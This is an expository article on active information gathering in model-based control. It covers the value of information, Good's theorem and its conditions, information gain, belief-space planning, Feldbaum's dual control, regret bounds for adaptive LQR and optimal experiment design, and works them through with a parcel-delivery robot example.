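# Active information gathering about dynamics and about the objective

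## What a controller may not know, and what it is worth to find out

A controller is a program or device that chooses actions for a machine. A model-based controller chooses them by predicting their results. It can be wrong about how the world responds to its actions (the dynamics) or about what it is supposed to achieve (the objective). Active information gathering means choosing actions, including questions, partly for what they will reveal about the dynamics or the objective. Researchers in control theory, statistics, economics and machine learning have all studied it.

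A robot carrying parcels from a gatehouse to a front door can take a short, steep ramp or a long, level path. It does not know how well its wheels grip the ramp. The ramp also crosses a lawn, and the robot does not know whether its owner minds it driving there. It would learn about the grip from a trial run, but it will probably have to ask the owner about the lawn.

### The control problem

Such a problem is usually written as a Markov decision process (MDP). Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) give the standard definition in *BAMDP Shaping*. An MDP has a set of states $s$ (where the robot is, whether it still has the parcel) and a set of actions $a$ (motor commands, and here also questions). The dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The reward $R(s,a)$ measures how good a step is, and a discount factor $\gamma$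 between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

The wheels' grip is a parameter of $T$, and the owner's attitude to the lawn is a parameter of $R$. Write $\theta$ for whatever the robot does not know. Its belief $b(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over the possibilities, and Bayes' rule revises it after each observation $o$:

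$$b_o(\theta) \propto P(o \mid \theta)\, b(\theta).$$

The physics of wheels and sensors determines $P(o \mid \theta)$ for the grip, but for a question to the owner it is a response model, an assumption about how likely each answer is given what the owner wants.

### A worked value of information

Suppose for now that the owner does not mind the lawn, so that only the grip is in doubt. Delivering by the ramp gives a reward of 10 if the wheels grip and −10 if they slip. The path gives 4 either way. The robot believes with probability 0.6 that the wheels grip, so the ramp's expected reward is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and the robot takes the path.

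Now give it a free, infallible test before it sets out. With probability 0.6 the test shows good grip and the robot earns 10 on the ramp; otherwise it takes the path and earns 4. The expected reward is 7.6. The value of information is the expected best reward after the observation minus the best expected reward before it, so here it is 7.6 − 4 = 3.6. In symbols, with $V(b)=\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)R(a,\theta)$ for the best expected reward under belief $b$,

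$$\mathrm{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_o[V(b_o)] - V(b).$$

Some authors use the same name for related quantities. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply it to the first term alone. Lidayan and colleagues measure it after a particular history has happened, so bad news can have a negative value.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the robot tests its grip by briefly spinning its wheels, and the result is right four times in five. The ramp is a better choice than the path only if the belief in grip is above 0.7. A favorable result raises that belief from 0.6 to about 0.86, so the robot would take the ramp, and the test is worth 1.76. If the result is right only three times in five, a favorable one raises the belief to just 0.69. The robot would then take the path whatever the test showed, so the test is worth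 nothing.

The same calculation works for the lawn. Suppose the grip is known, and the owner is content with probability 0.6 (reward 10) and annoyed otherwise (reward −10). A truthful answer from the owner is then worth 3.6. The formula is the same for testing a wheel and asking a person. The two can differ only in where $P(o \mid \theta)$ comes from and in whether asking changes $\theta$.

Ronald Howard worked through a richer case in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. A company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, or its rivals' lowest bid, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost in advance would add 1/96 to that profit. Knowing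 the rivals' lowest bid would add 27/96, because the company could then decide whether to win. Knowing both would add 29/96, which is more than the sum of the two separate values. Howard also pointed out that an imperfect test of an unknown can't be worth more than perfect knowledge of it.

### Why free information does not hurt, in expectation

A classical theorem explains why none of these values was negative. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had a version in the 1920s, in a note published only much later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954, and Raiffa and Schlaifer applied the value of information to the economics of sampling in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961. The best-known proof is in a short 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, which Skyrms sets out in full in *The Value of Knowledge*.

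The argument takes three steps. First, the robot's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, average out to its present belief: $\mathbb{E}_o[b_o]=b$. Second, the expected reward of any one fixed action is a weighted sum of the probabilities in $b$, so its graph against the belief is a straight line. $V(b)$ is the highest of these lines at each point, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is a convex function. Third, by Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at the average point. Hence

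$$\mathbb{E}_o[V(b_o)] \ge V(\mathbb{E}_o[b_o]) = V(b).$$

For the robot, with $p$ the probability of good grip, $V(p)=\max(20p-10,\ 4)$. The graph is flat at 4 up to $p=0.7$ and then climbs to 10 at $p=1$. An infallible test moves the belief to 0 or 1. At $p=0.6$, the straight line between those two endpoints has height 7.6, which is above the curve by the 3.6 found earlier. The poor test moves the belief to 0.5 or 0.69, both on the flat stretch, so it gains nothing. Seeing a test result never lowers the expected value, because the controller can still do what it would have done without it.

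The theorem is about expectations, and the robot can still be unlucky. With the test that is right four times in five, there is an 8% chance that the wheels slip after a good verdict. The conditions behind the theorem matter more:

- The reward function is fixed. The same $R(a,\theta)$ scores the decision with and without the observation.
- The prior and the observation model are correct. Suppose the robot trusts its wheel-spin test to be right four times in five when its verdicts are in fact coin flips. Half the time it takes the ramp for an expected 2, half the time the path for 4, and its true expected reward falls from 4 to 3. By its own calculation it has gained 1.76.
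- The observation changes nothing except the belief. It costs nothing, leaves the same actions open, does not disturb $\theta$, and prompts nobody else to act differently. Skyrms's example of a violation is the comedian Lou Costello, who has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
- The controller updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action, and it expects to do both.

Real planners don't fully meet the last condition, since they search only some of the available actions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose a planner draws $K$ candidate actions after the answer, each within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$, and rewards span a range $D$. Its expected shortfall is then at most $\varepsilon+(D-\varepsilon)\delta^K$, and asking is still worthwhile if the ideal gain exceeds this bound. Skyrms shows that the result still holds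 when an observation shifts probabilities without making anything certain, as a blurred camera image might, provided the agent expects its later beliefs to equal its present ones on average.

The conditions are easier to meet when a controller is learning how a wheel behaves than when it is learning what its owner wants. A controller that can influence what it learns about its objective may violate several of them at once.

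### Information gain

Information gain is a common substitute for the value of information. It is the expected fall in the entropy $H$ of the belief, $H(b)-\mathbb{E}_o[H(b_o)]$, where $H(b)=-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$ measures uncertainty in bits. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) applied Claude Shannon's measure of information, from communication theory, to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Information gain does not depend on rewards, and Howard thought that this ruled it out as a guide to decisions, because if losing all one's assets on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, the news of either carries the same information.

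The robot's options show how much the two measures can differ. The last row adds an unknown, the colour of the front door, which is equally likely to be red or blue and does not affect the delivery.

| Observation | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Infallible grip test | 0.97 | 3.6 |
| Grip test, right 4 times in 5 | 0.27 | 1.76 |
| Grip test, right 3 times in 5 | 0.03 | 0 |
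| Colour of the front door | 1.00 | 0 |

A robot that maximised information gain would go and look at the door.

Information gain can be a misleading measure even when the uncertainty is relevant. In *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that must track its own position and can move fast or slowly. Moving fast adds more uncertainty about its position, and the sensor reading afterwards supplies the same number of bits at either speed. Information gain is measured from the belief after the motion but before the reading, so it does not penalise moving fast, although the robot ends up less sure of where it is. Lauri and colleagues therefore penalise the uncertainty that remains after the reading.

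Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two criteria on ambiguous questions, with a language model simulating the user. Their assistant asked a clarifying question only when its estimated value exceeded that of answering at once. An otherwise identical variant used information gain in place of task reward. With one small model, the value-based assistant reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after 5.6 questions on average, while the variant asked up to 9 and stayed below 0.54. The scores are close, so the value-based rule helped mainly by asking fewer questions.

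Information gain remains popular because it is easier to compute. Wei (2024) proved in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that a bonus for information gain can make up part of what planners lose by ignoring the fact that they will learn later. The bonus can also distract them from the task.

### Planning over beliefs

So far the robot has made one decision after one observation. Usually it makes many decisions, and its ordinary actions also give it information. Suppose it has two deliveries to make, is unsure only about the grip, and has no separate way to test it. The path earns 4 each time, for a total of 8, but shows nothing about the ramp. If the robot tries the ramp first, it expects only 2 from that delivery but learns whether its wheels grip. That raises the expected reward from the second delivery to 7.6, for a total of 9.6, so the ramp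 is the better first choice. A controller that always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward would stay on the path and never learn whether the wheels grip. Control theorists call a closely related behavior the turn-off phenomenon.

To get this right in general, the planner treats its belief as part of the state. The pair $(s,b)$ contains everything relevant to the future, and one Bellman equation, the recursion that defines the value of acting optimally, covers acting and learning together:

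$$V(s,b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_\theta b(\theta)R_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o}P(o\mid s,b,a)\,V(s',b_o)\Big].$$

Here $o$ includes the next state $s'$ and anything else the robot sees or hears. The first term is the reward it expects now. The second accounts for the value of the belief it will hold next, so an informative action is valued exactly as much as it improves later decisions, and the equation needs no separate bonus for curiosity. This is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP with a hidden part, here $\theta$. Lidayan and colleagues use an equivalent form, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which replaces the belief with the whole history of states, actions and rewards. Including rewards in the history suits an agent that receives its reward as a signal, but the delivery robot gets no such signal from the lawn.

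Wei, following Howard, defines the value of information in this setting as how much better the optimal policy performs than one that plans as if it would never update its belief. For the two deliveries, this is 9.6 − 8 = 1.6. The optimal policy does not always explore. With discounting, it tries the ramp only if $\gamma$ exceeds 5/9.

Solving the equation exactly is rarely possible. Beliefs are continuous even when the world has only a handful of states, so, as Lauri and colleagues note, the planner would have to find a value for uncountably many of them. Looking ahead from the current belief alone avoids that problem, but with ten actions and ten possible observations, a plan ten steps deep has $10^{20}$ branches. Exact algorithms use the fact that over a finite horizon $V$ is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, but the number of functions can also grow very quickly. With three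 actions and two observations, it can grow from 3 to 27, then 2,187, then more than 14 million in three steps, before the algorithm discards the redundant ones.

Practical systems therefore approximate, often by looking one observation ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this and call their estimate myopic. The robot example shows how this can fail when the robot is again unsure about both the grip and the owner's preference. The ramp earns 10 if the wheels grip and the owner does not mind, and −10 otherwise, with each condition independently 0.6 likely. If the robot learns that the grip is good, the ramp is still worth only 2 against the path's 4, so a grip test alone has no value. By the same calculation, asking the owner alone has no value either. Doing both is worth 2.16. If each observation reduces the reward even slightly, a planner that looks one observation ahead will neither test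 its wheels nor ask.

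## Dual control: probing a system while controlling it

In 1960 and 1961 the Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum pointed out that an input to an imperfectly known system both directs the system towards a goal and probes it, because the response carries information about how the system works. These two aims often conflict, because a large input is informative but may also push the system off course. Feldbaum called the problem of choosing inputs with both aims in mind dual control. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with adaptive control, which considers only past observations. A dual controller also accounts for the observations it will make later. Planning in this way amounts to planning over beliefs, and machine-learning researchers now call it Bayesian reinforcement learning.

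### A plant with an unknown gain

Klenske and Hennig illustrate the problem on what may be the simplest possible plant (the engineers' word for the system under control). Its state $x$ is a single number, and so is the input $u$:

$$x_{k+1}=a x_k+b u_k+\xi_k .$$

Here $\xi_k$ is Gaussian noise with variance $Q$. The controller observes $x$ exactly and knows $a$, and its goal is to bring $x$ to zero. It does not know the gain $b$, but has a Gaussian belief about it with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For the delivery robot, $x$ could be its distance from the centre line of the path, $u$ a steering command and $b$ the strength of the steering.

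Suppose the controller has one move left and pays $x_{k+1}^2+Uu_k^2$, where $U$ is the price of using the input. Averaging over the noise and the belief about $b$, the expected cost is

$$(ax+\mu u)^2+\sigma^2u^2+Uu^2+Q .$$

The term $\sigma^2u^2$ appears because $u$ multiplies any error in the estimate of $b$. A certainty-equivalent controller acts as if $b$ were exactly $\mu$, so it leaves this term out. A cautious controller keeps it. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives the two laws:

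$$u_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{a\mu x}{\mu^2+U},\qquad u_{\text{cautious}}=-\frac{a\mu x}{\mu^2+\sigma^2+U}.$$

Take $a=1$, $x=1$, no input cost, noise variance 1, mean gain 0.1 and gain variance 1. Under the controller's estimate, the gain has a 46% chance of being negative, in which case the input would push $x$ in the wrong direction. Certainty equivalence applies $u=-10$, because a gain of 0.1 would need an input that large to bring $x$ to zero. Its expected cost is 101, compared with 2 for applying no input. The cautious law applies about −0.1, for an expected cost of 1.99.

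The two inputs also differ in how much they teach. After the move the controller can compute $x_{k+1}-ax_k=bu+\xi$, and dividing by $u$ turns this into a measurement of $b$ with error variance $Q/u^2$. For Gaussian beliefs Bayes' rule simply adds the inverse variances, $1/\sigma^2+u^2/Q$, so the new variance is

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2=\frac{\sigma^2Q}{u^2\sigma^2+Q}.$$

Certainty equivalence reduces the variance of the gain from 1 to 0.01, but as a side effect of an input with a very high expected cost. The cautious controller reduces it only to 0.99, so it will face nearly the same problem at the next step. An input of −1 would have halved the variance for an expected cost of 2.81, but neither law is designed to find such a compromise.

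More uncertainty makes the cautious controller learn even less. If the gain variance is 100, the controller applies an input of −0.001 and the variance falls only to 99.99, an effect called the turn-off phenomenon. Klenske and Hennig write that such a system will never learn or act, which is right in the limit of very large $\sigma^2$. At moderate values the turn-off can be temporary, because noise eventually carries $x$ far from zero. The cautious input then grows in proportion to $x$, and the larger input incidentally reduces the uncertainty about the gain.

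### Why probing needs two steps

Information gained from the last move of a run is useless because the controller has no further decisions to make. The cautious law is therefore optimal for that move. Probing can be useful only when at least two moves remain.

Let the controller make two moves and pay $x_1^2+x_2^2$, starting from $x_0=1$. The algebra is simplest if the mean gain is exactly 0, with everything else as before, so that the cautious law would apply no input at all. A first input $u$ makes the expected value of $x_1^2$ equal to $2+u^2$. The controller then sees $x_1$, updates its belief to a mean $\mu_1$ and a variance $\sigma_1^2$, and makes its last move cautiously, which leaves an expected $x_2^2$ of $x_1^2\sigma_1^2/(\mu_1^2+\sigma_1^2)+1$. Averaging this over the possible values of $x_1$ gives the total

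$$J(u)=4+u^2+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{z^2}{1+u^2z^2}\right],$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable. Doing nothing costs 5. For small $u$ the total is approximately $5+u^2-3u^2$, so a small probe costs $u^2$ immediately and saves three times as much on the next move. The best first inputs are about 0.44 and −0.44, with a total of 4.87. Either sign works, because both reveal $b$ equally well. Klenske and Hennig found the same shape by random sampling in their own two-step example: the expected cost has a minimum on each side of zero.

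Probing reduces the cost by less than 3% here, because only one later move benefits from what it reveals. In a longer run every later step would benefit, but the calculation soon becomes intractable. The second input is a ratio of polynomials in the unknown gain and the noise, and the expectation of the resulting cost generally has no closed form. Each further step raises the degree of the polynomials. Klenske and Hennig knew of no case where sampling had worked over longer horizons with a continuous state.

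### Tse and Bar-Shalom's approximation

Edison Tse and Yaakov Bar-Shalom published a practical approximation in 1973. It treats the unknown parameters as extra state variables that never change, and it chooses each input as follows.

1. Propose an input for the present step and predict the next state from the current mean estimates. From there, plan the rest of the run by certainty equivalence, as if there were no noise. This gives a nominal trajectory.
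2. Run the estimator forward along that trajectory. Nobody knows the future measurements, so the method assumes that they will match the predictions. The estimated means then stay where they are, but the variances still shrink, by amounts that depend on the proposed input.
3. Approximate the cost of small departures from the trajectory by a quadratic function. Working backwards from the end of the run gives a weight for each future variance, and the weighted variances are added to the cost of the nominal trajectory.
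4. Repeat with other proposed inputs, apply the cheapest, and start again at the next step.

*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) splits the total cost into three terms. The deterministic term is the cost of the nominal plan. The caution term covers uncertainty that the present input cannot reduce, though the input affects how much that uncertainty adds to the cost. The probing term covers the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its later decisions, and its weights are approximately the value of reducing that uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, the deterministic term is smallest at an input of 2.53. As the input grows, the caution term rises steeply while the probing term falls gently, so the sum of all three terms is smallest at a lower input, 1.33.

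Tse and Bar-Shalom's method has no separate weight on probing to tune, because the probing follows from its predicted effect on performance. Paulen and Fikar (2019), in *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty*, call such controllers implicit. Explicit dual controllers add a separate reward for exciting the plant, and their designers have to decide how much weight to give it. Implicit methods need more computation. In the 1970s, their method took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108 mainframe for a run of 20 periods with three state variables and six unknown parameters. Klenske and Hennig have since extended it to nonlinear dynamics, including models built from Gaussian processes and small neural networks.

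### Exact and worst-case solutions

Exact solutions remain rare, and each depends on strong assumptions. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, treat a plant without memory. Its output is $y=u^\top\theta+e$, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector and $e$ is Gaussian noise, so only the belief about $\theta$ carries over from one step to the next. The horizon is infinite and costs are discounted, but they can be arbitrarily large, which usually prevents a proof that the Bellman equation has a single solution. They get round this by observing that, whatever the input, the expected squared length of $\theta$ under the next belief is on average the same as under the present one. When costs are measured relative to that quantity plus one, repeated application of the Bellman equation converges to a unique solution.

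Their result is exact only for a substitute problem, in which the random part of each observation takes countably many values but has the same mean and variance as in the Gaussian problem. It is an open question how much the optimal policies for the two problems differ. In their numerical example, the input with the lowest immediate cost equals the current estimate $m$ of the unknown. The optimal policy differs noticeably from this input only when $m$ is close to zero and the variance is large. An input of size $m$ would then reveal little about the unknown, as in the turn-off example.

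Anders Rantzer takes a different approach that uses no probability distribution over models. Rantzer's slides, *Dual Control*, give two reasons: dynamic programming over beliefs is prohibitively complex, and the stochastic formulation is not robust to errors in its structural assumptions. The alternative is a game in which an adversary picks both the model and the disturbances, and the controller minimises the worst-case loss.

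*On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) solves one such game explicitly. The plant is $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$, the controller measures the whole state, and inputs are not penalised. The unknown matrix $A$ rotates or reflects the state and stretches it by a known factor $\alpha$. The matrix $B$ is the identity or its negative, so each input acts directly on one state variable, but the controller does not know in which direction. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the state grows without control, and no fixed linear controller can stabilise the plant for both signs of $B$. An adaptive controller can do so. It can also keep the total squared state within a factor $g^2$ of the total squared disturbance (apart from a term for the starting state) exactly when $g\ge\alpha+\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$.

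The optimal policy scores the evidence for the best-fitting model. The controller uses certainty equivalence when the score is above a threshold, which grows with the size of the state, and randomises the input when it is below. The random input has the same mean-square size as the certainty-equivalent input, but its average is only a fraction of that input, and the fraction falls to zero when there is no evidence. A cautious controller would have reduced the input and learned little. Rantzer notes that two inequalities in the proof still need elaboration. In simulations with 10 and 100 state variables, the controller brought the state under control after almost exactly 10 and 100 steps respectively, just when it had enough data to estimate the matrix in every direction. The estimate then improved more slowly, because a well-controlled plant produces less informative data.

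*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) allows a wider range of unknown input vectors, which can differ in direction and strength as well as in sign. But the controller must know $A$ and has a single input, and the solution guarantees a bound on performance instead of the exact optimum. In one simulation, an unstable plant starts near a direction in which the state shrinks by itself. The controller does nothing for three steps, because exploring is not yet worthwhile. It then randomises its input for one step and quickly learns the input vector.

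### When deliberate probing pays

Probing is pointless in some problems, and a theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse identifies many of them. It applies to linear dynamics with a quadratic cost, where the controller must estimate some hidden quantity. The control has a dual effect of second order if past inputs influence the covariance of the estimation error. If they do not, certainty equivalence is optimal. This covers the textbook case of a known linear plant with noisy sensors, where the error covariance does not depend on the inputs. The unknown gain is different because $u$ appears in the formula for its variance. Bar-Shalom and Tse also argued the converse, that certainty equivalence is optimal only without a dual effect, but Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample, as *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts.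 Inputs can therefore affect what a controller learns even when it is not worthwhile to change them in order to learn more.

Even with a dual effect, the benefit of dual control can be small. Bar-Shalom and Tse compared controllers on seven versions of a two-period problem with an unknown gain, averaging 10,000 simulated runs for each input they tested. Four of the versions show the range of results (lower costs are better).

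| Version | Certainty equivalence | Cautious | Approximate dual | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain −0.5, expensive input | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.35 | 17.23 |
| Mean gain −0.5, cheap input | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.65 | 12.50 |
| Mean gain 0, cheap input | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| Mean gain −0.5, intermediate state free | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

Most of the improvement in the first two rows comes from caution. A constant force was pushing the plant away from zero, so the controllers had to apply sizeable inputs and learned the gain as a by-product. When the mean gain is 0, the certainty-equivalence and cautious controllers apply no input and so learn nothing about its value, while the dual controller reduces the cost by 22%. In the last row, the optimal first input is 0.85, larger than the cautious controller's 0.49, which suggests that some extra excitation was worthwhile.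 The approximate dual controller applied only 0.08 and did worse than certainty equivalence.

Paulen and Fikar's simulation of a batch filtration process shows the same accidental learning in a more realistic chemical-engineering example. In this process, a membrane holds back one dissolved substance while water washes out another, and the controller adjusts how much water to add so as to finish as soon as possible. Three parameters of the membrane's flow rate are uncertain by 10% either way. A controller given their true values would finish in 9.25 hours. An adaptive controller that updated its estimates but never probed took 9.27 hours, a little over a minute longer. The dual controller added some water early to sharpen its estimates and practically matched the optimum.

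The adaptive controller did so well because the best first step, filtering without adding water, both raises the concentration of the retained substance as fast as possible and gives the most informative measurements about the parameter that determines when to switch to the next phase. Paulen and Fikar concluded that a dual controller "would not be essential" for this plant. The dual controller also took minutes to compute its inputs, while the adaptive controller only had to evaluate a formula. Paulen and Fikar suggest using the dual calculation at the design stage to find out whether a plant needs a dual controller.

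Two recent papers analyze mathematically when probing helps. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) studies linear plants whose inputs affect how informative the sensors are. With a single state variable, there are three regimes, depending on how strong the information is. In the first, using the measurements gives only a bounded advantage over ignoring them. In the second, certainty equivalence gains an advantage that grows in proportion to the length of the run. In the third, only a controller that probes can achieve such growth. *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control* (2026) derives an exact boundary for experimentation in a continuous-time model with a finite horizon.

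### Regret over a long run

For long runs, researchers usually ask how fast regret grows. The standard test problem is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which has a plant $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$ and a cost quadratic in the state and the input. Regret is the total cost over $T$ steps minus $T$ times the average cost of the best controller for the true $A$ and $B$. A controller that never improved would have regret proportional to $T$.

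Certainty equivalence can fail in this way. Under a feedback law $u=Kx$, the next state depends on the dynamics only through $A+BK$, so models with the same $A+BK$ fit the data equally well. With $K=-0.6$, for example, a scalar plant with $a=1$ and $b=1$ behaves like one with $a=1.6$ and $b=2$, since $a+bK$ is 0.4 for both. If a wrong model yields the feedback law already in use and predicts the same data, the data give no grounds for abandoning that model.

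Adding random noise to the input breaks the tie, and a rough calculation shows how much regret this adds. Let the noise at step $t$ have variance $1/\sqrt{t}$. Over $T$ steps, the noise itself adds regret of order $\sqrt T$. Information about the model accumulates at the same rate, so after $t$ steps the squared estimation error is of order $1/\sqrt t$. Near the optimum, the regret from using a slightly wrong model is proportional to the squared error, and summing it over the run also gives $\sqrt T$. More noise would increase the first term, and less would increase the second. With this schedule, a run four times as long has only twice the regret.

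Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) review how theorists arrived at this rate in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*. In 2011, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári reached it, up to logarithmic factors, with a method that acts on the most favourable model still consistent with the data. Mania and colleagues showed in 2019 that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves the same rate, and Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that no method can do better in the worst case when the dynamics are fully unknown. In that worst case, elaborate probing can therefore improve on plain noise only by a constant or logarithmic factor.

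Such a factor may still matter in practice. Added noise keeps disturbing the plant even in directions that ordinary control already explores. In *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards*, Bartos, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead lower the nominal cost of states and inputs that past data cover poorly, so the controller explores those directions while solving what is usually an ordinary LQR problem. They prove the same $\sqrt T$ rate, and in 200-step simulations of an aircraft and a drone, their method learned more efficiently than the alternatives they compared.

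Some plants allow much lower regret. Vignola and colleagues prove that certainty equivalence can achieve expected regret of order $\log^2T$ under controller identifiability, the condition that every error the data cannot reveal is also harmless for control. In the scalar plant with both $a$ and $b$ unknown, this condition holds only if the objective does not penalize the input. The best feedback gain is then $-a/b$. Data collected under this gain cannot distinguish the true plant from one in which both numbers are, say, 10% larger, but both plants have the same ratio and so the same best controller. If the objective penalizes the input, the best gain no longer depends only on the ratio, and the condition fails. The earlier plant with a known $a$ and no input penalty also satisfies the condition, because once the controller has a rough estimate of $b$, the input $-ax/b$ is large enough to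 keep improving that estimate.

The controller does some probing, but only during an initial warm-up of length proportional to $\log T$, when it adds noise to a feedback law already known to stabilise the plant. It also needs rough bounds on the parameters, and it returns to the stabilising law if the state grows too large. In simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, Vignola and colleagues compared a learner that was given the division of the motor's force between cart and pole with one that had to estimate it. The first learner's regret grew slowly, as the theorem predicts, and the second's grew visibly faster.

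Removing the penalty on inputs does not by itself guarantee low regret. Vignola and colleagues construct a family of plants in which the best controller uses almost no input, and a small unknown parameter determines whether that input should be positive or negative. Controlling such a plant well therefore reveals almost nothing about the correct sign. Every learner has regret of order $\sqrt T$ on some member of the family, whatever the penalty on inputs. This difficulty resembles the turn-off problem, but over a long run.

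*Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (Liu, 2026) extends the question to plants observed only through noisy sensors. For a given family of possible plants, worst-case expected regret stays bounded, grows logarithmically, grows as a fractional power of $T$, or grows linearly in $T$. If exact algebraic numbers describe the family, a finite procedure can determine which of these four rates applies before the controller has collected any data. Regret stays bounded when all the plants share one optimal controller, because the controller then doesn't need to learn which plant it is controlling.

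In Liu's example of regret proportional to $T$, the sensor measures only one of two state variables. The unmeasured variable contributes to the cost, and an unknown parameter determines how the measured variable affects the unmeasured one. Inputs change only the unmeasured variable, so no input, however large, produces evidence about the parameter. If the cost depends only on the inputs and on what the sensor measures, this cannot happen, and regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$.

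## Exploration designed to identify the dynamics

A dual controller probes the plant while controlling it, so it must trade off probing against task performance. A simpler arrangement is to run an experiment first, estimate a model from the data, and only then control the plant. Only the quality of the resulting model matters during the experiment, so the state may go almost anywhere, within limits on the length of the run and the energy of the inputs. For over a century, statisticians have studied which experiments are most informative, in a field called optimal experiment design.

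### What an input can reveal

Suppose the delivery robot does not know the gains of its two motors, $\theta_1$ for the left and $\theta_2$ for the right. It sends them commands $u_1$ and $u_2$ and measures its forward speed,

$$y=\theta_1u_1+\theta_2u_2+e,$$

where $e$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2=1$. If it only ever runs the left motor, with $u=(1,0)$, it can learn $\theta_1$ as precisely as it likes and will still know nothing about $\theta_2$. Equal commands to both motors reveal only the sum of the gains. To learn both numbers, the robot needs inputs in at least two different directions.

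The Fisher information matrix expresses this exactly. It measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when the parameters change, and for this model it is

$$F=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_k u_ku_k^\top .$$

The inverse of $F$ is the covariance of the least-squares estimate, and no unbiased estimator has a smaller one. Ninety tests of the left motor give $F=\mathrm{diag}(90,0)$, which has no inverse, and the variance of the estimate of $\theta_2$ is infinite. If the robot uses 45 of those tests on the right motor instead, $F=\mathrm{diag}(45,45)$ and the estimate of each gain has a variance of 1/45. Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough for the information to keep growing in every direction.

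In a plant with memory, $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$, the vector $\phi_t=(x_t,u_t)$ replaces $u_k$ in the formula. The experimenter chooses $u_t$ directly but can influence $x_t$ only through earlier inputs. Ordinary feedback $u=Kx$ also ties the input to the state. With a single state variable, every $\phi_t$ is then a multiple of $(1,K)$, so $F$ has rank one and the data cannot distinguish models with the same $a+bK$. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) states that, in general, more experiments reduce the excess control cost to zero only if the Fisher information is positive in every direction in which a parameter error raises that cost. A fixed, nearly optimal feedback law without added noise can violate this condition.

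### Ranking experiments

Comparing two experiments requires reducing $F$ to a single number. The A-optimal design minimises the trace of $F^{-1}$, which is the sum of the parameter variances. The D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $F$, which shrinks the volume of the region where the parameters probably lie. For a Gaussian belief that starts out very vague, the D-optimal design also maximises information gain.

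The two criteria can lead to different designs. Suppose the robot's right motor accepts only half-size commands, so each test of it yields a quarter as much information as a test of the left motor. With $n_1$ tests of the left motor and $n_2$ of the right, the variances are $1/n_1$ and $4/n_2$. The D-optimal design still splits 90 tests equally. The A-optimal design assigns 60 of them to the right motor, where the estimate is worse.

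*ASID* (2024) applies the A-optimal criterion to robots that handle objects. The robot first follows an exploration policy chosen to make the trace of $F^{-1}$ small, which is enough to identify the physical parameters its task depends on. Fisher information adds up over time like a running cost, so designing an experiment becomes a standard optimal control problem, as *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) explains. Expected information gain is harder to optimise this way, so that paper replaces it with an approximation that carries the Fisher matrix as an extra state variable.

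### Exploring for a known task

Neither criterion depends on what the model will be used for. Suppose the robot's route bends mostly to the right, so the left motor does most of the driving, and a squared error in its gain is 16 times as harmful as one in the right motor's. The best design then minimises $16/n_1+4/n_2$, which reverses the A-optimal allocation between the two motors.

| Design for 90 tests | Left | Right | Sum of variances | Cost-weighted error |
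|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 45 | 45 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| A-optimal | 30 | 60 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Weighted by the task | 60 | 30 | 0.150 | 0.400 |

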